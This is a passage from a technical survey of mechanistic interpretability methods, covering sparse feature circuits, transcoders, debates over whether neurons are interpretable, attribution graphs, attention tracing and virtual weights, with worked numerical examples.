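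The researchers scored each virtual weight by how much removing it would change the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. The weights that helped the model still outnumbered its original parameters, so good features do not guarantee a small circuit.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Neither an SAE nor a transcoder reproduces its target exactly. For an SAE, the activation is x = x̂ + e, where x̂ is the reconstruction and e is the error. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream made its predictions about as good as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq argued that the usual way of reporting error hid this, because a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is far worse than one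 from 4.5 to 5.0. The estimate relies on extrapolated scaling curves and on dictionaries from 2024, but it covers only a single SAE, and a circuit needs several at once.

Samuel Marks and colleagues, who introduced sparse feature circuits, dealt with this by adding e back as an extra "error node". The model then runs exactly as before, and the errors don't accumulate from layer to layer. But nobody can interpret an error node, and it may carry information the task needs.

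Including error nodes in a circuit also favors bad dictionaries, as *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out. The worse the SAE, the more information ends up in the error nodes, and the fewer features the circuit needs to be faithful. If an SAE always outputs zero, then e = x, so a circuit made only of its error nodes would be perfectly faithful and contain no features.

A claim that 50 features carry out a task should come with the circuit's faithfulness when the error nodes are also ablated. If ablating them lowers faithfulness from 0.9 to 0.3, most of the circuit's performance depends on computation that the features don't describe.

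Training makes a transcoder match a layer's outputs, but even when its error is small, the transcoder may compute those outputs by different intermediate steps and may behave differently on unusual inputs. A circuit of transcoder features is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers have to test it by intervening on that model.

### Feature circuits for subject-verb agreement

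Marks and colleagues' main test case was subject-verb agreement. The model reads the beginning of a sentence and has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. There are four templates, and three of them put another noun in the way:

| Beginning of sentence | Right verb | Contrasting beginning | Right verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
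| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

"Sparse Feature Circuits" places SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. It estimates each feature's effect on the logit difference with integrated gradients, as EAP-IG does for edges, and keeps the features whose effect is above a threshold. These features are much more specific nodes than whole heads or layers. The method worked on models up to Gemma 2 2B, but it needs much more compute in larger ones, since an 80-layer model would need 240 SAEs.

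The Gemma 9B project reduced this to four SAEs, placed on the residual stream about ten layers apart. Later layers get all their input from the stream, so these four points capture all the information the model carries forward. With so few SAEs, the researchers could leave out error nodes. They also replaced the threshold with a learned mask, much like edge pruning but over features, so that the search accounts for how features work together.

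The mask produced smaller and more faithful circuits than integrated gradients on every task tested. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 features. The gap between the two methods was narrower for agreement across a relative clause. Ablating all 55 features of a circuit for that task in the full model reduced the model's preference for the right verb to zero, so the model does rely on them.

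The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake by Gemma 9B. The model can usually tell what Python will print when a program looks up a name in a dictionary, including the error message when the name is missing. The circuit relied heavily on features that detect repeated tokens, and these fire on any repetition, not just on names that are valid keys. The researchers therefore wrote a dictionary with the names and numbers swapped, so that looking up "Ethan" should cause an error even though "Ethan" appears in the dictionary. The model gave the correct error message a probability of 8%, compared with 66% for the first digit of a number. A faithfulness score alone can't provide this kind of prediction, but the test used only one prompt, and its layout was unusual.

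With so few SAEs, the circuit doesn't show where the model computes anything. A feature that forms in an early layer and matters only at the end appears at every SAE in between. On the indirect object task, the circuit had to include a separate feature for each name at all four points, which made it large and hard to read.

### Circuits made of neurons

Feature dictionaries are worth the extra work and error they introduce only if they produce better circuits than neurons do. Earlier comparisons suggested that they did, but Arora and colleagues argued that those comparisons represented neurons with the wrong numbers and scored them with a poor method.

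In Llama and most other recent models, a neuron has two input vectors, g and u, and one output vector, w. Its activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and it adds a w to the residual stream. SiLU(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z, so it acts as a gate, nearly closed when g · x is very negative and open when it is large and positive.

Earlier work had measured the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which is the sum over all neurons of each neuron's activation a times its output weight vector w. Each coordinate therefore mixes thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning meaningful features with individual neurons during training, rather than with the output coordinates. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made circuits about 100 times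 smaller.

They closed the remaining gap with a scoring method called RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a number that is fixed for a given prompt. For an input of 2, SiLU multiplies by 0.88 and outputs 1.76. The ordinary gradient is 1.09, so a gradient estimate would credit the input with 2 × 1.09 = 2.18, more than the actual output. RelP freezes the multiplier at 0.88 and credits the input with 1.76. It also freezes attention weights and normalisation. Where two signals are multiplied together, it halves the credit for each so that the product isn't counted twice. RelP needs one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

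The neurons were chosen using 300 pairs of sentences for each template, and the circuits were tested on 40 others by replacing everything outside the circuit with its average. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. The model has about 459,000 neurons, and the count of 200 treats the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes. SAE features did no better at the same circuit size, even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes, which should have helped them. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models with a different set of SAEs supported this conclusion, but better dictionaries might still outperform neurons.

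The connections were much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. That is too many edges for a person to read through, although a list of 200 neurons would be manageable.

They also examined questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which an earlier study had analysed with a cross-layer transcoder in a different model. From the 257 neurons the search returned, the researchers picked 23 with especially clear descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that the earlier study had reported, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states, and changing any other group except "state" also changed the answer. In most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single "say a capital"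 neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The interventions show that most of these groups affect the answer, but the grouping itself is less well supported, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons, about a tenth of the circuit, by hand with the earlier result in mind.

### Whether neurons are already interpretable

Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a broader case for neurons in late 2026. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons that had led researchers to use dictionaries. He had helped discover some of those neurons as a co-author of *Zoom In*. That paper's example of superposition was a car feature that seemed to be spread across several dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could reassemble it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads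 that combination and that he knows of no other published example.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the small ones used broader concepts rather than packing unrelated ones together. For example, a small network had a single neuron for all cars, where a larger one had several for different kinds.

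For language models, he estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He attributes many apparently unrelated jobs to gradual growth. For example, one neuron detected "iy" early in training, then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

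Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It tests three claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts.

- **Few neurons matter at a time.** Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each token raised the loss by 2.9%.
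- **Most neurons have one main role.** The researchers traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped the cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.
- **Short descriptions predict what a neuron does.** AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When it guessed the neuron's strong activations token by token, the guesses undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.

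Random text is an easy comparison because most of it is unrelated to the neuron. Undoing the damage is a harder test, but it covers only strong activations. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the description were wrong.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron's output is always a multiple of one fixed vector, whatever makes it fire. They translated these vectors into words with the J-lens, which uses derivatives to estimate how a vector in an earlier layer affects the final layer, then applies the unembedding. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

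One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The neuron looks polysemantic judging by its inputs, but its output is "John" in both cases. An automated description of when it fires doesn't mention "John". The neuron adds "John" only when its activation is negative, so the vector it adds is −w, which a description based on strong positive activations would miss.

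The 1% figure is consistent with earlier findings that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because it counts cases rather than neurons and concerns a neuron's output. Someone tracing a circuit backwards from the "John" neuron would still find different inputs for the Gospel and for the program, and would have to keep the two cases separate.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that a vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so a circuit for recalling a fact may be large even if each neuron in it is readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

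### Objections to the neuron results

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It leaves out the model's shared expert, which processes every token alongside the experts that the router selects, because Tigges and colleagues did not ablate it. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that including the shared expert raises the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

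The post then applies the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 models. In four families of ordinary models without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
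| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers are compatible with a circuit of 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, because that circuit only has to account for a preference between two verb forms, with every other neuron left at its average value. The larger numbers cover everything that goes into the model's predictions, so a full explanation of even one token in Gemma 3 27B could involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. This is a problem for reading a whole model, but less so for studying one behaviour.

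Expert neurons may also look clean partly because the router sorts tokens before the neurons receive them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective as the router's grouping did. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token. It also plans a separate test of Cammarata's 90% estimate.

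The choice of texts may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that explanations are most useful when a model behaves unexpectedly, and suggests repeating the tests on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Descriptions that hold on ordinary text could fail on all of these.

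Other researchers still treat polysemanticity as normal. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, use several AI agents to explain neurons because they find that many neurons respond to several distinct concepts. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, the principal components of a layer's activations gave more complete and more understandable explanations than the layer's neurons did. On Cammarata's account, AlexNet's outdated architecture might explain this result, but nobody has shown that it does.

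In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, neurons could be good nodes for a circuit, but the edges between them could still be hard to interpret, because every edge passes through the residual stream. The 100,000 edges in Arora and colleagues' agreement circuit are consistent with this.

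### Sparse weights and decomposed weights

One way to get a circuit with fewer edges is to train a model with fewer connections. OpenAI researchers trained a transformer on Python code while forcing most of its weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. The restriction makes the model less capable than an ordinary one of the same size, and studying it does not explain models that already exist.

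Lin and colleagues released a tool for exploring this model in April 2026 and warned that the work was not yet fully validated. One of the model's neurons has its strongest positive activations on the keyword "for" and its strongest negative activations on the function "sorted", so the two signs need separate descriptions. The model has so few connections that researchers can study its weights one at a time. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim set individual weights to zero and measure how the predictions change on many pieces of code. They aim to write a short program for each weight that predicts when the weight matters.

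Parameter decomposition works on an ordinary trained model instead. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes another:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Training looks for a split in which each input needs only a few subcomponents, so that removing the others barely changes the output. For example, let v₁ = (1, 1), u₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (1, −1) and u₂ = (0, 1). The matrix is then

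W = [1 1; 1 −1]

On the input (1, 1), the output is (2, 0). The calculation uses all four weights, but the first subcomponent produces the whole output, and removing the second doesn't change it. On the input (1, −1), the roles are reversed. The subcomponents add up to the original matrix, so reconstruction error can appear only when researchers remove the ones that seem unnecessary.

Linsefors cites a result from VPD, Goodfire's version of this method, as evidence for her view. After training, fewer MLP subcomponents were still in use than there were MLP neurons. If the layers performed more separate computations than they have neurons, as superposition would allow, a successful decomposition should have found more subcomponents than neurons. However, a method that merged several computations into one subcomponent would also give a low count, so the strength of this evidence depends on how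 well the decomposition worked.

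## Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the features active on a single prompt influenced each other and the model's next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph needs only one prompt, whereas ACDC and edge attribution patching (EAP) need a set of prompts for a chosen task and a contrasting version of each prompt. Researchers can therefore use attribution graphs to look for mechanisms they hadn't thought of. But they have to train a feature dictionary first, and the graph describes a substitute for the model rather than the model itself.

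### The replacement model

The first step is to replace the output of every MLP layer with that of a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The attention layers stay unchanged. Running this replacement model is a demanding test of the transcoder, because an error at one layer changes the input to the features at all later layers.

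Ameisen and colleagues compared the top predictions of the original and replacement models on varied text, using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easy cases. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's top prediction 50% of the time. It did better than replacements built from single-layer transcoders or from neurons with their weak activations set to zero.

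A replacement model that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a second, local one for each prompt. They run the original model and record everything it computes. They then add an error node at each layer and token position to supply the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their recorded values. On that prompt, every activation and logit in the local model then matches the original exactly.

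The match is exact by construction, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops at them. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

### Computing an edge

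With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation function. This is a JumpReLU, which passes its input on unchanged if the input is above a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The input to a feature is therefore a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the contribution is

edge(s → t) = a_s × w_st

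where a_s is the source's activation and w_st adds up every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. Some routes run straight through the residual stream, and others pass through attention heads.

Suppose that a "Texas" feature is active with strength 3 at the token "Dallas", and that a "say Austin" feature reads the stream at the last token. The two positions differ, so the influence has to pass through attention. Let the decoder vectors that the "Texas" feature writes before the relevant head add up to (2, 1). The head's W_OV matrix swaps the two coordinates, giving (1, 2), and the head pays 0.5 of its attention to "Dallas", so (0.5, 1) arrives at the last token. If the target's encoder vector is (0.4, 0.6), then

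w_st = 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.8

edge = 3 × 0.8 = 2.4

Suppose the target's other incoming edges are 1.5 from a "say a capital" feature, 0.5 from an error node and −0.4 from another node. The feature's total input is 4.0, which exceeds its threshold of 1, so its activation is also 4.0. "Texas" accounts for 60% of this, and without it the activation would be 1.6.

One backward pass per target gives all of its incoming edges, with gradients blocked at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalisation. The calculation resembles EAP, which estimates the effect of a change in the original model and can be far off where that model is strongly nonlinear. In an attribution graph, the edges into each feature add up exactly to its input, but the replacement model may not compute its answer the way the original does.

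The graph has nodes only for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely outputs. It leaves out features that other features have suppressed, even if the output depends on their being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from Haiku, in which features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, researchers need to see that the "can't answer" features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", so a contrasting prompt was again needed.

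### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers take absolute values and rescale each node's incoming edges to sum to one. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influences are the entries of

A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

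For example, suppose an output gets 60% of its input from feature F and 40% from an error node, while F gets 75% from a token and 25% from another error node. The token's influence on the output is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and the errors account for the other 0.55. The graph's replacement score is 0.45, the share of influence that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt. Completeness, a more lenient measure, is the average share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error, weighted by the node's influence. In this example it is (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.75) / 1.6 = 0.66.

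By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence. This typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. On one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes with a completeness of 0.87. Taking absolute values makes two strong paths that cancel each other both look influential.

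Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features into supernodes. For example, in a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter, D, mattered for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues grouped such features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

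By 2026, researchers were using language models to help label attribution graphs. *ADAG* (2026) groups a graph's nodes into clusters and labels them automatically. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, its labels range from the obvious "Dallas Texas" to the puzzling "Huntington state names". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) labels individual features based on the texts that activate them most. On a similar prompt, one active feature was labeled "capital (economics)" because the texts that activate it most are about loans and capital markets. The label fits those texts but poorly describes the feature's role in a question about state capitals.

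### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known graph explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, wanted to know whether the model works out the state first or has simply memorised the sentence. Their transcoder had 30 million features. After grouping, the graph had two main routes to the answer:

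- "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features.
- "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which also activate "say Austin".

The graph also contained shortcuts that reach "Austin" without the middle step, so the two-step route explains only part of the answer.

To test the graph, the researchers inhibited features in the original model, setting one group at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation. They chose the feature labels and groups before running these tests. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to give answers that weren't capitals.

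In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" inside the model. They first made a graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", and found "California" features in the place of the "Texas" ones. When they inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" can't explain this result, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Swapping in places other than US states also worked in some cases, but required stronger activations.

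Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is guaranteed. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researchers choose a range of layers for the intervention and hold everything before the end of that range at values computed from the change. Any feature inside the range that the change affects directly must respond as the graph predicts, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on the model's final answers. Interventions that multiply features by a negative number can show that a group of features influences the answer, but they overstate how much the answer normally depends on that group. In the worked example above, removing "Texas" lowers "say Austin" to 1.6, but reversing the sign of "Texas" brings the input down to −0.8 and switches "say Austin" off.

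### How often the graphs are informative

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is a judgement, and the published cases come from the successful quarter. In one case, Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" were active on the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing them there changed the final word, but suppressing them at other tokens had no effect. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

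Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs more systematically by ablating features in the original 18-layer model and comparing the changes in later features with the influence the graph had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which. They then made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, and the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The gap widened over further layers, so a graph's short connections are more reliable than its long chains. The sizes of the effects also became much less accurate than their directions.

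### Replications in open models

Outside groups rebuilt the method within months. A joint report by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, describes two open libraries. Circuit Tracer makes graphs for small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, with either single-layer or cross-layer transcoders. EleutherAI's library, Attribute, supports cross-layer transcoders. Anyone can also make graphs in a browser on Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* includes a graph of the Dallas prompt for Gemma-2-2B, built with single-layer transcoders.

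The graphs for these models were generally sensible, though some parts were missing and nobody could interpret some others. The joint report also notes that error nodes often block the important paths. The researchers tried to fix this on GPT-2 by training the transcoders further to make the whole replacement model's predictions match the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the graphs explained slightly less, with the replacement score dropping from 0.723 to 0.705.

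Training now takes less compute. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for cross-layer transcoders, reports training one with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Its graphs for that model and GPT-2 have replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of 0.95. These scores measure how much influence the graph can trace, not how often the replacement model gives the right answer.

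Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* also compares attribution graphs for GPT-2 Small with a known mechanism, the one the model uses to complete a range of years with a later year. Earlier work had found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones, whatever the starting year is. Goodfire's graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" included features for large numbers and late dates. The feature with the strongest connection to the answer "18" fired on later years in historical text, including a date in Roman numerals.

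When Goodfire varied the starting year, however, these features didn't behave like the neurons. The strongest one promoted endings above about 60 regardless of the starting year, so it favoured 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 06 to 14 and promoted endings between about 10 and 30. The transcoder seems to have divided a general comparison into rules for particular ranges. A graph for 1711 would show only the rules that apply to 1711, so a researcher who didn't already know the neuron circuit might not realise that the model makes a general comparison.

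### Why a head attends where it does

Because attention patterns are frozen, researchers can trace what a head moves between tokens, but not why it attended to one token rather than another. For some prompts, that choice is the main thing to explain. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show how the model found it. The 2021 analysis of induction heads had already explained this step in much smaller models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that the graph could count as a step backwards. Attribution graphs have the same limitation on multiple-choice questions, where they trace the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but don't show how the model knew that B was correct.

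Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap with query-key attribution. Since a head's queries and keys are linear in the residual stream, researchers can expand its attention score in terms of features. If features with strengths f_m and directions d_m describe the stream at the query position, and features with strengths g_n and directions k_n describe it at the key position, the score is

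score = Σ_m Σ_n f_m g_n (W_Q d_m) · (W_K k_n) + terms for biases and errors

Each term belongs to one pair of features. If a query feature has strength 2, a key feature has strength 3 and the dot product of their transformed directions is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the attention score. Researchers sort the pairs by the size of their contributions and examine the largest.

For "Aunt Sally", the heads that carried the name attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". They had to change 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the rest. Other heads had apparently been compensating, much as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 Small.

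The method also found a mechanism that the earlier graphs could not have shown. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, information flowed from much the same features on "banana", and the main difference was which heads carried it. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does when it doesn't. Swapping "yellow" for "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct sums from incorrect ones. The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear sign of this.

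Attention remains harder to trace than MLP layers. The number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues placed a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. Edges through the MLP layers are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied, which loses the transcoder's main advantage. The method also explains the score for one token at a time, although the softmax makes the attention each token receives depend on the scores of all the tokens. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered the scores of other words, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand.

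### Steps that the transcoder skips

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a model's activations through different intermediate steps than the model uses. Ameisen and colleagues found a likely case with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With single-layer transcoders, the graph contained a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in successive layers. The cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1, which made the graph much easier to read. But the single-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other along the path. The cross-layer graph lacks this interaction, so it is wrong if the interaction occurs in the original model.

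The training objective can reward such omissions. Ameisen and colleagues penalise each active feature by

λ tanh(c ‖W_dec‖ a)

where a is the activation, λ and c are constants, and ‖W_dec‖ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined into one long vector. Suppose that a model writes "Texas" in layer 3, and that layer 8 reads "Texas" and writes "Austin". A faithful transcoder needs two features. If each has activation 1 and a decoder of length 1, and c is 1, the penalty is 2 × 0.76 = 1.52, in units of λ. A single feature that responds to "Dallas" in questions about capitals could write both outputs itself. Its joined decoder has length √2, so its penalty is only 0.89.

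The reconstruction is equally good either way, so training would favour the single feature. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" leads directly to "Austin", and the "Texas" step is missing. This can't happen with a single-layer transcoder, because a feature in layer 3 can't write to the output of layer 8.

A shortcut needs a separate feature for Dallas, Houston and every other city in Texas, whereas one "Texas" feature serves them all. Shortcuts should therefore be more likely in large dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues saw slight signs that larger dictionaries matched the direction of the original model's responses less well, though skipped steps are only one possible cause. The real Dallas graph included "Texas", so the penalty doesn't always lead to a shortcut.

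Average path length is an ambiguous measure of graph quality because shortcuts are possible. In an example about capital cities, the average path from prompt to answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones. Ameisen and colleagues count shorter paths as an advantage because they are easier to follow, but a path could also be shorter because the graph skips a step that the original model takes. Researchers can check for this by changing the suspected middle step in the original model, as in the swap from Texas to California, but a graph that omits the step won't help them identify it as one to test.

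### Features that change when training is repeated

The nodes may also be specific to one training run of the transcoder rather than belong to the model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Some features were near-copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. In the last third of the layers, these features made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for every transcoder but one. They were much rarer in early layers.

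Most of the features that recurred when the researchers repeated the training were these near-copies. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, they trained dictionaries of several sizes twice from different random starting points. Features with a close match in the second run accounted for only about 30% of all activations in a dictionary of 32,000 features, and 14% in one of a million. A graph built from a second run would therefore contain mostly different nodes. The supernodes might be more stable, since two runs can divide the same concept into different features, but the researchers compared only individual features.

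The results also weaken the case for transcoders over neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found that a replacement model that kept only the most active neurons was worse than one that used a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this, then added a small trained correction to the neurons' combined output. The corrected version matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct therefore makes little difference to the predictions. Transcoders still had advantages, including features for specific two-word phrases that single neurons almost never captured in the ordinary models tested.

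### From one prompt to the whole model

The joint report calls attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Combining many graphs might reveal the general method, though the choice of features can hide it. For example, other researchers have found that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry, but transcoders produce features that resemble entries in an addition table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

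Virtual weights can be used to study connections between features beyond a single prompt. For a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight from one feature to another is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the decoder vectors that the earlier feature writes in the layers before the later one. Like the virtual weights of ordinary transcoders, it is the same on every prompt and leaves out attention. Ameisen and colleagues used these weights to study addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, keeping only the features active on at least 10 of 10,000 sums. Most of the connections made sense, with features for particular numbers feeding the table-like features, which fed features for the sum's last digit or approximate size.

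The results of interventions were mostly consistent with this account. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the correct tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing those for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

Virtual weights are much harder to read when they aren't restricted to one kind of prompt, because interference can produce a large weight between two features that are never active together. Olah, Turner and Conerly write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025) that avoiding these interference weights was the main reason for studying graphs of single prompts.

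Ameisen and colleagues proposed ranking connections by how they are used on real text. Write V_ij for the virtual weight from feature i to feature j, a_i and a_j for their activations, and E for an average over text. Their score, called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), is

TWERA = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation. A weight of 5 between two features that are never active together therefore scores 0, while a weight of 0.5 scores 2 if this average is 4. The score filters out much of the interference, but it is also 0 when one feature reliably switches another off, because the two are never active together. It can also rank a tiny weight highly just because its features are often active together.

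Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) tested whether these rankings help predict what a feature does. Researchers usually describe a feature by the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes, but two features can be similar in both respects and still have different effects.

Two features fired on "green" and had similar top examples, but on a question about the colour of grass, only inhibiting the first changed the answer to "Red". The first feature's highest-ranked connections led to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second feature's connections led to features for colour codes in software, and inhibiting it changed the model's answer about the code for green.

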